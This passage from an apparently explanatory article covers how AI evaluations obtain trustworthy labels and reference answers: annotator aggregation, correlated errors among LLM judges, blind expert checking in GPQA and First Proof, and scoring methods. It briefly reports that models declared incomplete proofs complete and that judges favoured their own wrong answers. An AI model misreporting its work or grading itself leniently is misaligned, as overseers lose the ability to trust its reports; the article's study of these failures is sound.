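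This works without an answer key because how often annotators agree with one another is evidence of how accurate they are. Suppose annotators A, B and C label 100 comments, half of them toxic. A agrees with B on 58 comments and with C on 58, while B and C agree with each other on only 52. All three agree on 34. Measured against the majority vote, A is 82% accurate and B and C are each 76% accurate. These figures are too high, because each annotator's own vote helped to make the majority. The next estimates are 78%, 70% and 70%, and after many more rounds they settle at 90%, 60% and 60%. Dawid and Skene described the procedure as "slow but sure". If errors are independent and equally common on toxic and non-toxic comments, no other better-than-chance accuracies would produce these rates of agreement. On the 18 comments where A disagrees with both B and C, the estimated probability that A is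 right rises from 31% to 80%.

The method still depends on most annotators being better than chance. Accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would fit the same 100 comments equally well, and only the starting guess keeps the procedure from producing them.

Passonneau and Carpenter used the model to decide which dictionary sense a word had in a sentence. They collected up to 25 crowd labels per sentence for 45 words. Trained students had agreed poorly on many of these words, with an alpha below 0.50 for 20 of them. But for 42 of the 45 words, the model gave 80% of the sentences a label with a probability above 0.99. The crowd's labels cost $0.33 per sentence, compared with $0.70 for the students' labels.

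Those probabilities are the model's own estimates and may be unreliable. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) checked such estimates on 39 human-labelled datasets with known answers. Dawid–Skene was overconfident, so labels with a stated probability of 0.99 will tend to be right less than 99% of the time. Majority vote was underconfident, so a label with 70% of the votes was typically right more than 70% of the time. Averaging the two methods and rescaling the result reduced the error in majority vote's probabilities from 12.0% to 8.5%, but the rescaling requires some gold labels.

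### Adding language models to the panel

Language models are a cheap source of extra labels, and a single model can be a good annotator. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 published papers. Models agreed with the human coders about as much as the coders agreed with one another, and crowd workers agreed with the coders less. However, counting several models as independent votes causes problems.

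Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels per item. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

n_eff = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. However many similar judges one added, the figure would stay below 2.6. By Kohli's estimate, ten human labels on the same items were worth 5.8.

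The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to reach about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible, since the test included many items on which people disagree. But even on items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

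Better models may not cure this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, although random choice would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't show which one. (Developers also use agreement between models to look for wrong answer keys, and shared errors limit that too.)

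Dawid–Skene doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the true label. Suppose an 80%-accurate person calls a comment toxic, and three 70%-accurate models that always copy one another call it not toxic. Treating the models as independent gives "not toxic" a probability of 76%. But the models' labels amount to a single vote, so "toxic" is actually more likely, with a probability of 63%. Dawid–Skene would do worse if it also had to estimate the accuracies, because it would estimate that three annotators who never disagree are perfect. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a subtler case in which assuming independence gives the wrong label even when each judge's accuracy is known exactly. In Kohli's main test, Dawid–Skene scored 70.7%, slightly below the plain vote.

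*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid–Skene for models in limited circumstances, such as when kappa between models is below 0.4 or when one model is suspected of consistently scoring too high. This is reasonable because the method can correct a fault that only one model has. Human labels also help, since with only two annotators, the labels alone can't show which one is wrong when they differ. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two models and took its starting error rates from 400 human gold labels.

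### One trusted expert or a panel

A single 90%-accurate expert does about as well as three independent 80%-accurate annotators, and applies one standard throughout. The developer has no conflicting labels to settle and knows whom to ask about a strange one. hamel.dev recommends using a single expert at most companies, and adds that if a team seems to need five experts to judge one interaction, its product's scope may be too broad.

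A developer who relies on a single expert can't see that expert's errors. In a panel, individual tendencies partly cancel out and disagreements show which labels to check, but a lone expert's tendencies go into every label unnoticed. Even the best of the three retina specialists missed 18% of the moderate or worse cases that the group later found. Passonneau and Carpenter object that relying on one trustworthy annotator leaves open how anyone knows the annotator is trustworthy.

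A developer can answer part of that objection with a small amount of extra labeling. A second expert labels a sample without seeing the first one's answers, which reveals personal tendencies, and the first expert relabels some old items, which reveals lapses. Neither check will reveal a misconception that both experts share. Detecting one takes evidence from outside the panel, such as a laboratory result or a record of what happened later.

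## Writing and checking reference answers

When several annotators label text "toxic" or "not toxic", a majority vote can correct one annotator's mistake. Voting doesn't work for written answers because three experts will write three different ones, so developers usually ask one expert to write the reference answer and others to check it.

### From commission to release

The question about Nixon can illustrate the steps if we start from a worse draft of it. The developer commissions an economic historian, who writes "In what year did the United States leave the gold standard?", answers 1971, and records a source and a line of reasoning. A second historian receives the question without the answer and replies "1933", the year Franklin Roosevelt's government stopped exchanging dollars for gold at home. Both historians know their subject, but the question is ambiguous. The writer adds Nixon's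 name, and a third historian, who has seen neither version, answers the new question with 1971. An editor who took no part in the writing approves the item, and the developer releases it with this record:

Version 2 of item 412 reads, "In what year did Richard Nixon take the United States off the gold standard?" The reference answer is "1971", and "August 1971" is also accepted. The source is Nixon's televised address of 15 August 1971, which ended the exchange of foreign governments' dollars for gold. Americans had lost the right to exchange dollars for gold in 1933, so version 1, which didn't name Nixon, also fitted that year. The blind answer was "1933" to version 1 and "1971" to version 2, which added his name.

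The version number matters because scores on different versions aren't comparable. If a later reader doubts an answer, the writer's reasoning helps them see whether the writer made a mistake or read the question differently.

A reference that nobody has checked can still have everything in this record except the blind answers. A reference counts as checked when a qualified person other than the writer has tested it and the record shows what that person saw and concluded. "Reviewed by experts" may mean only that someone glanced at the answer and found it plausible.

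The check also has to cover every part of the reference answer that the developer will use. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of the exam Humanity's Last Exam, can include an item with a faulty explanation if the problem is valid and the final answer is correct, because scoring normally uses only the answer. That is defensible for a test, but a developer who trains a model on the explanations needs to check those too.

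### How GPQA's makers checked their questions

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is a well-documented example of blind checking. It has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who held or were working towards doctorates in those fields. Its makers wanted questions that people couldn't answer by searching the web, to use in research on how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. An expert in the same field answered each question blind and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a second expert answered the revised version blind. Three skilled people from other fields then tried to answer it with unrestricted web access.

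*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) restates GPQA's results, in which experts matched the question writer's answer 65% of the time. Non-experts scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, after spending more than 30 minutes per question on average. GPQA's makers then read the experts' comments and found that the expert had clearly made a mistake in a quarter of the disagreements. Counting those cases as agreement gives 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35, or 74%. The other 26% could be flawed questions or mistakes that the experts never recognised.

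Agreement among experts is evidence that the answer key is right, but non-experts' failures are evidence only that the question is hard, since people are also marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 questions have wrong keys, and most non-experts miss all 10 of those and 54 of the other 90. Keeping only the questions they miss raises the share with wrong keys from 10% to 16%. Questions filtered for difficulty therefore also need to be filtered for correctness. GPQA Diamond, the subset that developers usually report, uses both filters. On each of its 198 questions, most non-experts were wrong, and either both experts gave the writer's answer or one did and the other had made a clear mistake.

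The dataset cost about $120,000, not counting the lead researcher's salary, and experts earned almost $100 an hour. A rough budget for one question is two hours, with 30 minutes for the writer, 15 for each of the two experts and 20 for each of the three non-experts. Spread over the 198 Diamond questions, the $120,000 comes to about $600 each.

Some errors got through. One physics question referred to the Kraus operators of a quantum state, although such operators describe a process that changes states, and one of its coefficients was wrong. The first expert, who admitted to a careless mistake, still accepted the intended answer and said a solver could have reached it by ruling out the other options. The second expert pointed out the bad wording, but it stayed in because the makers had planned only one revision, after the first expert's review.

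Estimates of how many such flaws remain in Diamond are rough. According to the benchmark index labindex, the research group Epoch AI estimated that about 8% of the questions, or about 16, may be invalid. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical test for questions where stronger models agree on an answer that differs from the key, and it flagged six of 165 Diamond items. Those six may have correct keys but very tempting wrong options, which GPQA's writers were trying to produce.

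Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a top score of 96.3%, or about seven misses, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If 16 questions are invalid, the model still gave the stored answer to at least nine of them. Some flawed questions still point to their intended answer, as the one about Kraus operators did. The answers may also have leaked into the training data, or the 8% estimate may be too high. Either way, researchers can learn little more about the best models from the test, and Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* calls it "clearly saturated".

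### Why the second expert should answer first

A reviewer who sees the proposed answer may miss problems that a reviewer who answers the question independently might catch. A historian who sees "1971" beside the ambiguous question thinks of Nixon at once and may never notice the other reading. People who follow a finished argument tend to adopt its assumptions. Approving the argument also takes less work than objecting to it, because an objection needs a counter-argument.

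Suppose 10 of 100 four-option questions have wrong answer keys. A reviewer who sees the keys approves all the right ones and, say, half of the wrong ones, so 5 of the 95 approved keys are wrong, or 5.3%. A blind expert who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, matches 72 of the right keys and, on average, 0.7 of the wrong ones, so fewer than 1% of the matched keys are wrong. But the blind expert also disputes about 27 questions, 18 of which had correct keys, and somebody has to settle them all. The reviewer who saw the keys disputes only five, so a developer who judges reviewers by how smoothly the work goes will prefer the check that lets more wrong keys through.

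Blind answering catches far fewer wrong keys when both experts share a misconception. If the second expert repeats the writer's mistake on half of the ten wrong keys, 5 of the 77 keys they agree on (6.5%) are wrong.

Experiments on language models support the same conclusion, though they can't show how strongly people are swayed. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model write 12 candidate solutions to each of 30 competition problems and compared ways of picking the best. When the model scored its own candidates, the pick was right 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.7% for taking its most common answer. The pick was right 56.7% of the time, the highest score possible with those candidates, when it was the answer favoured by a panel of models that had each solved the problem without seeing the candidates. The panel both included other models and worked without seeing the candidates, so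 the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

When blind answering is too expensive, hidden gold items can at least show whether reviewers are reading critically. *DeepFact* (2026) altered sentences from AI-written research reports to add errors, such as invented references and conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and hid them among the claims that PhD-level specialists were checking.

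### References that models draft or label

Developers can save experts' time by having software draft the reference answers and paying people to correct them. The editors then see a proposed answer first, and a fluent draft may be harder to doubt than a colleague's notes. As a precaution, developers can have editors answer a sample of the prompts before opening the drafts, then compare their answers with the drafts.

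The experts who audited computer-generated questions for *VeRA* (2026) did reject a good many. Of 2,299 questions that the software had made harder, 1,733 passed at first with their answers and another 454 passed after repair. In a separate audit of 220 fresh variants of existing problems, the experts found no errors at all, but that doesn't mean the error rate is zero. If a share e of the references is wrong, the chance that n independent ones all pass is (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the error rate:

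e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 209 variants that were newly generated rather than restated, the bound is 1.4%. But variants of the same problem get their answers from the same program, so one fault could make all of those answers wrong. Counting each of the 149 families of variants once raises the bound to 2.0%. Both figures assume that the auditors caught every error in the variants they checked.

Some datasets have no human labels. *PolyRoute* (Khan and K S, 2026) tested whether software can send customers' messages in 12 languages to the right department (billing, technical or other). A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote each message to suit an assigned department, which served as the gold label. The same model then read the messages without their labels, and the researchers kept the 1,289 of 1,420 for which it chose the assigned department. They used 322 of these as the test set. A model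 from a different family, gemma4-31b, labelled the test messages without seeing the gold labels and agreed with them on 313, or 97.2%.

The second model's agreement is decent evidence against random errors, but like any agreement score, the 97.2% counts shared mistakes as successes. The published 95% interval, 94.8% to 98.5%, accounts for chance in which messages ended up in the test, but not for shared mistakes. In six of the nine disagreements, the gold label was "other" and the second model chose "technical", which suggests that the brief doesn't define "other" well enough.

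Such mistakes can be common. In Liu's experiments, four models all gave the same wrong answer on 3.0% of GPQA Diamond questions and 14.3% of those in MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question. The panel's consensus was right on only 37% of the GPQA questions, so today's best models may have quite different rates.

The check also misses faults that don't affect the label. Khan and K S found two messages filed under Turkish that appear to be in English, and both have the correct department. The first filter also removed many messages that could reasonably go to either of two departments, though real customers will send plenty like them. It kept 97% of the "technical" messages but only 80% of the "other" ones, and left only one Korean "other" message in the test.

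There is also a circularity here. PolyRoute's leaderboard lists an independent language model's accuracy as 97.2%, the same figure as in the label check. Using the agreement between the model and the labels to judge either one requires already trusting the other. Having native speakers label a few dozen messages would provide some independent evidence.

When models disagree with a human-written answer key, the developer should review the item but not automatically overwrite the key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer against the key. A language model that could search authoritative sources then checked 998 of these questions and found the key wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%. The key was wrong much more often among disputed questions from MMLU, an older exam covering many school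 and university subjects, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026).

### Long answers in medicine and mathematics

A long answer can contain both correct and incorrect sentences, so a single overall rating may hide errors. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of reviewing replies to patients. They took 100 questions from real patients with reference answers written by doctors, added answers from two language models, and paid six physicians $25 an hour to rate all 300 answers. Three physicians rated each answer, sometimes as a whole and sometimes by judging up to six of its sentences separately.

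Physicians took an average of 239 seconds to rate a whole answer and 460 seconds to rate it sentence by sentence. With three physicians, that cost about $5 per answer for whole-answer rating and $10 for sentence rating. Rating by sentence raised chance-corrected agreement on correctness from 0.74 to about 0.90. It lowered agreement on relevance from 0.71 to about 0.3, because a sentence may only make sense as part of the whole reply. Agreement on whether the answer warned of risks was poor with both methods, which isn't surprising, since no single sentence shows that a warning is missing. Reviewers of long references should therefore check facts sentence by sentence, judge relevance on the whole text, and use a separate list to check for omissions.

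Mathematical proofs take far more time. In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that they have solved but not published. For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked contributors for a complete proof of at most eight pages with accurate citations. Before any testing, contributors also wrote a statement about the proof's strategy and novelty and the problem's difficulty. One pair of contributors needed several days to find their result, although a referee thought the right specialist could do it in hours. A group of three took four to five weeks, and another pair worked seriously on theirs for four to five months.

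No one can ask a second expert to spend five months answering blind, so a referee read each human proof, and the authors revised some of them as a result. Each of these reference proofs had only one referee, suggested by its own author, while each AI proof had two or three. This lighter check does less harm than it would in an exam, because the referees judged each AI proof on its own merits rather than against the author's. The human proof mainly guaranteed that the problem had a solution of reasonable length. Even so, adding a second referee whom the author hadn't suggested would have been an easy improvement.

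A reviewer who must read the argument can still be told to look for errors in it. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos report that the AI models they used on the project's first set of problems often declared their own proofs complete. When the team told a different model to audit a proof with "ruthless rigor", it found bugs, sometimes in proofs of problems it couldn't solve itself.

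Producing such references now costs far more than answering the questions. In the third round, in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra attempted all ten problems for $36 and solved seven (First Proof, 2026). ProofCouncil, which academics built on several commercial models, solved nine for $1,888. A problem could count as solved even if the solution contained minor errors (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). Thirty expert reviewers had to meet for two days to grade the results.

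### Why some references stay private

Published answers tend to end up in training data, and a model that has seen the answer may repeat it without solving the problem. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives this as one of OpenAI's reasons for dropping that well-known public programming test. Search causes a similar problem, because a model that finds a published proof hasn't shown that it could have produced one.

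The first round of First Proof, in February 2026, dealt with both problems by using unpublished proofs. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions in *First Proof*, posted the answers in encrypted form, and released the readable versions about a week later. Because the encrypted files were already online, the authors also couldn't quietly improve a proof after seeing what the models had written.

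Keeping the answers secret was difficult because the authors had to test questions on commercial models to see whether they were too easy. By their reading of the terms, Google kept such chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. In the second round, the organisers ran these trials only through services that kept nothing. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't available on those terms, so they couldn't try the problems on it before the real test.

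Older material online was also a risk. The mathematician Martin Hairer had put a very short sketch of one proof on a personal homepage, and a model cited it as if it were the full argument. During the week when the questions were public, Armstrong and colleagues saw a model find a new write-up that they suspected came from another entrant. They told the model to ignore anything dated 2026. For the second round, the organisers kept the questions private as well and ran every test themselves.

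A reference answer that has been kept secret may still not be the best possible answer. Tamara Kolda wrote the reference for one first-round question and judged a model's solution better because it needed less computation. The main idea of the model's solution turned out to be in an earlier paper, which the model hadn't cited.

Outsiders also have to trust private reference answers that they can't inspect, and some parties may still have access to them. FrontierMath, for example, keeps nearly all its problems hidden from the public, but OpenAI, which funded it, has access to some of the problems and solutions. First Proof publishes its problems, human proofs and referee reports after testing, so anyone can look for mistakes. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) did the same with proofs of up to 12 pages. But nobody can use the published problems again as a fair test, and the project's founders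 estimate that a typical mathematician creates and solves only a few suitable ones a year.

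## Comparing a response with a reference text

Once a developer has a checked reference, a person or program must decide whether each response gives the same answer. Scoring programs can compare the characters, the words or a numerical representation of the meaning, or they can use a language model to compare what the two texts claim. Suppose a patient asks a clinic's chatbot about weekend hours, and the reference is "The clinic is closed on Sunday". The false reply "The clinic is open on Sunday" shares more words with the reference than the true reply "It does not open Sundays".

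### Exact match

Exact match gives credit only if the response is identical to one of the references. The program usually normalises both texts first by lowercasing them and removing punctuation, extra spaces and articles such as "the". Both replies about the clinic still fail after normalisation. For the question about Nixon, "1971." matches "1971", but "It was in 1971" doesn't. "August 1971" matches only because the developer listed it as an accepted answer.

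*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring and 40.7% used nothing else. Only 17.1% used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

Exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects many correct ones. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, checked 141 answers to factual questions by hand. Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Containment, a looser rule, accepts any response that contains a reference. It rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones. It would also accept "1933, not 1971" when the reference is "1971".

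### Word overlap

Overlap measures give partial credit by counting the words that the response and the reference share:

precision = shared words ÷ words in the response

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

The false reply "The clinic is open on Sunday" shares five of its six words with the reference, so its precision and recall are both 83%. The true reply "It does not open Sundays" scores zero because it shares no words with the reference, since "Sundays" and "Sunday" count as different words. A program that strips word endings would find one match, but the true reply would still score far lower than the false one.

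BLEU and ROUGE, the best-known overlap measures, are much older than today's chatbots. Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 for machine translation. It calculates precision for single words and for runs of two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean, and lowers the score if the response is shorter than the reference. The false reply's four precisions are 5/6, 3/5, 1/4 and 0/3. Because the last is zero, the geometric mean is too, and plain BLEU gives both replies zero. Papineni and colleagues designed it for large collections of sentences, with the counts pooled. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for summaries, relies mainly on recall. It gives the false reply 5/6 for single words and 3/5 for pairs, and gives the true reply zero for both.

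These measures were useful when translation software often produced garbled text, because a garbled sentence shares few runs of words with a good one. They are much worse at distinguishing true fluent answers from false ones. A student can use all the right scientific terms and still reverse cause and effect. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, tested several ways of scoring 996 short science answers. Word overlap had an AUC of 0.741, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three language models reached 0.872 to 0.909 when they scored criteria such as whether the answer related the concepts correctly.

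### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors. The program compares the response's vector a with the reference's vector b, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. This method can detect that "It does not open Sundays" is related to the reference even though they have no words in common. Its typical failure is to measure shared subject matter more than agreement. "Open" and "closed" appear in much the same contexts, so the false reply may also score high, perhaps higher than the true one.

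Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, compared these measures on 604 pairs of answers, mostly to business and finance questions. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer, and the one that scored as more similar to a human-written reference counted as that measure's choice. BLEU's choices had a kappa of 0.02 with human labels, barely better than chance. ROUGE reached 0.26, and three embedding models reached between 0.24 and 0.38. LLM judges with the same references reached between 0.50 and 0.87.

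### An LLM judge with the reference

This kind of judge receives the question, the reference, the response and instructions for comparing them, and it returns a verdict or a score. To grade the true reply about the clinic, it only has to treat not opening on Sundays as equivalent to being closed on Sunday.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes comparing a response with a reference from judging without one, where the judge must work out for itself whether the response is correct. The 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek v3 judged responses to hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Its chance-corrected agreement with the correct verdicts was 0.72 without a reference and 0.98 with one. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 0.97 with a reference.

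The verdicts treated as correct in that test came from a program that also used the stored answers, so the test couldn't show the effect of a wrong reference. But the researchers also graded responses to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond questions by hand, and there too, recent models given the reference agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

Checking a response directly is sometimes easier than comparing it with a reference answer. If a question asks for any network of points and lines that contains a loop, countless answers are right, so it is simpler to look for a loop in the response than to compare the response with a stored network. A developer can write a program that looks for the loop, much as unit tests check code.

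Feng and colleagues later tested the main methods on 384 answers to new factual questions. Annotators had looked up the facts and judged each answer correct or incorrect. The table shows the average credit, out of 1, that each method wrongly withheld or gave.

| Method | Credit withheld from correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Word overlap (precision and recall combined) | 0.67 | 0.07 |
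| Containment | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| BEM, a model trained to recognise equivalent answers | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| LLM judge with references, yes or no | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| LLM judge with references and retrieved facts | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Exact match did worse here than in the earlier test, probably because many of the answers came from chatbots that reply in whole sentences. The yes-or-no judge was still too strict, mainly because reference lists are incomplete. In 26 earlier cases, annotators had judged an answer correct even though its reference-based label in the dataset was "incorrect". Judges given only the references scored these answers about 0.3 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them between 0.65 and 0.78.

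### Can a judge grade a question it can't answer?

Krumdick and colleagues compare a judge without a reference to a student who couldn't answer an exam question and now has to grade it without the key. They tested this idea on 200 questions. Forty came from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, a chatbot test for which GPT-4 had written the references. Fifteen of those references were wrong or inconsistent. In one, GPT-4 lost a minus sign and gave the area of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3. The researchers corrected these references by hand. Experts in business and finance helped write the other 160 questions and their references, which took about an hour per question.

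Six models answered every question, giving 1,200 responses. Three analysts labelled each response, marking it incorrect if it contained any mistake. The researchers dropped the ambiguous cases, which left 1,036 responses to grade individually, and used the same labels to build the 604 pairs. Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each judge worked without a reference, with a reference it had written, and with the human-written one.

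When GPT-4o graded single responses without a reference, its kappa with the analysts was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.21 on questions it had got wrong. With the human references, these rose to 0.59 and 0.67. GPT-4o's own references helped only on questions it had answered correctly. On the pairs, they gave a kappa of 0.78 for those questions and 0.14 for the rest, where it was comparing the responses with its own wrong answers.

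Human references nearly closed the gap for the two strongest judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that missing knowledge was the main cause. Some questions may also be harder for anyone to grade.

Human references helped all five judges. On single responses, their kappas ranged from 0.25 to 0.48 without a reference and from 0.63 to 0.78 with a human one. The paper's conclusion that a weak judge with good references beats a strong judge with model-written ones held in only one of its two tests. On single responses, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with references it wrote itself. On pairs, GPT-4o scored higher, with 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

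A reference's correctness matters more than whether a person wrote it. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, human references gave a kappa of 0.69 and GPT-4o references that people had verified gave 0.61, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. A developer can therefore save money by having people verify model-written references, but using unverified ones may be worse than using none. Verification doesn't remove judges' bias toward their own responses, though. Judges were more likely to pass wrong responses that they had written themselves, especially when they used their own references.

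The study's design probably makes human references look somewhat better than they are. The analysts had to grade as if these references were correct, so a judge given the same references used the same standard as the analysts, including any errors in it.

### How a weak judge changes a ranking

Even when the reference is correct, a judge has to recognise the same answer in a different form. Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems, and its makers trained an inexpensive model, Omni-Judge, to compare responses with the reference answers. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues revised the problems and tested the judge in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (2026).

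To produce Omni-MATH-2, a revised edition of Omni-MATH, a mathematician read all the problems twice and edited 647 of them (14.6%). The new edition also tags 247 problems as unsuitable for ordinary scoring against a short answer. Sixty-one of these originally came with an image, which was usually missing from the dataset. In 28 cases, GPT-5's reply noted that there wasn't enough information. Omni-Judge marked 27 of those replies wrong, and a newer judge, GPT-5 mini, marked all 28 wrong. Other tagged problems required a proof, although the reference was only a few words such as "Yes, proven", or required an estimate that the original contest would have scored by its closeness to the true value.

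On the remaining 4,181 problems, changing the judge changed the ranking of the five models:

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% (third) | 89.9% (first) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% (first) | 86.9% (second) |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% (second) | 84.5% (third) |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% (fourth) | 83.0% (fourth) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% (fifth) | 79.3% (fifth) |

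Two mathematicians checked which judge was right on 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers where the judges disagreed. Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of the 84 cases (96.4%) that did not involve dataset errors. Usually it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. In one case it rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the reference was 1/2 + √93/6, which is the same number.

The 96.4% figure applies only to answers on which the two judges disagreed. They agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers, which the audit didn't cover. GPT-5's total score changed by only about one percentage point, because Omni-Judge wrongly accepted some answers and wrongly rejected others. For Gemini 3 Pro, most of the errors were wrong rejections, which lowered its score by 6.5 points. The gap between the two judges' scores was about 3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and 12 on the hardest, so a weak judge can distort scores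 most on the problems meant to separate the best models.

GPT-5 mini is smaller than GPT-5, but it graded GPT-5's answers well because it had the references and only needed enough mathematics to compare the answers with them. The results therefore support a weaker claim than the paper's title, which suggests that a judge has to be as clever as the model it grades.

### Do stronger judges still need references?

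Strong judges still benefit from references, though usually less than weak ones. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models which of two responses followed an instruction better, and compared their choices with people's. The judges averaged 79.1% accuracy with references written by GPT-4o and 73.7% with the researchers' own prompt without references. Llama 3 8B improved from 72.3% to 77.5%, while the larger Llama 3.1 70B barely changed, from 85.6% to 85.9%. On a set of deliberately tricky examples, every frontier model tested as a judge also improved with human-edited references.

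More recent judges also do better with supporting material when a question has one right answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors a judge catches and the share of correct text it does not flag. On these questions, a judge scored 0.645 with no supporting material and 0.852 with the relevant background text. Adding the reference answer raised its score by another 0.05.

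In one experiment, using a more expensive judge didn't make up for a missing source document. Three models whose prices differed at least tenfold all scored between 0.565 and 0.587 when they checked claims without the document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The experiment withheld a source document rather than a reference answer, so it doesn't directly show that expensive judges need references. Stronger judges can answer more questions unaided, but developers also keep writing harder questions to test the strongest models.

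### Judges that reward resemblance

References can make a judge less accurate when many different responses would be good. Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to find factual errors in news summaries. When the judge had the original article, its balanced accuracy was 0.769. Adding a correct, human-written summary as a reference lowered the score to 0.618 and raised the share of correct sentences flagged as errors from 31% to 70%. This is probably because any summary leaves things out, so a true sentence about something the reference omits looks unsupported. The researchers tested only one set of summaries with one judge, but repeat runs gave similar results.

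Instructions to the judge can encourage the same mistake. The best-performing prompt in Shi and colleagues' study includes instructions to compare how closely each response matches the reference and to discourage content that goes beyond it. This can work for a narrow instruction, but for the message to the sister, it could lead a judge to mark down a kind, clear refusal for leaving out the gold response's dinner invitation or adding its own good wish. A rubric lists the criteria a response should meet, so the score isn't tied to one person's wording.

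### Judges that ignore the reference

A judge may also grade by its own knowledge instead of the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and checked whether judges still graded by the reference they were given. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy in grading by the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected responses that matched the new reference. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets. The largest losses came from substitute references chosen at random, which were often absurd. GPT-4o lost 22 points on the science questions when the substitutes were plausible.

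Following the reference helps when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, but it also carries errors in the reference into the grades. One Omni-MATH problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists four pairs, but (9, 2) also works, since 85 ÷ 17 = 5, and there are infinitely many others. GPT-5 gave the complete answer, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it was instructed to treat the reference as correct. If a judge could report "the reference may be wrong" alongside its verdict, it could grade by the reference and still send such items to a person.

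Developers can also test a judge before relying on its scores. For *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, three models from different developers grade each essay against a reference solution, and the median of their grades is the final score. Their instructions allow credit for a departure from the reference only if it is legally sound. The judges also grade three control answers for each case: the reference solution, the solution to another case, and a text that only repeats the facts. If a judge gives the other case's solution a high mark, it is probably rewarding legal style. A high mark for the repeated facts probably means that the judge is rewarding words copied from the question.

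## Tests and proof checkers as ground truth

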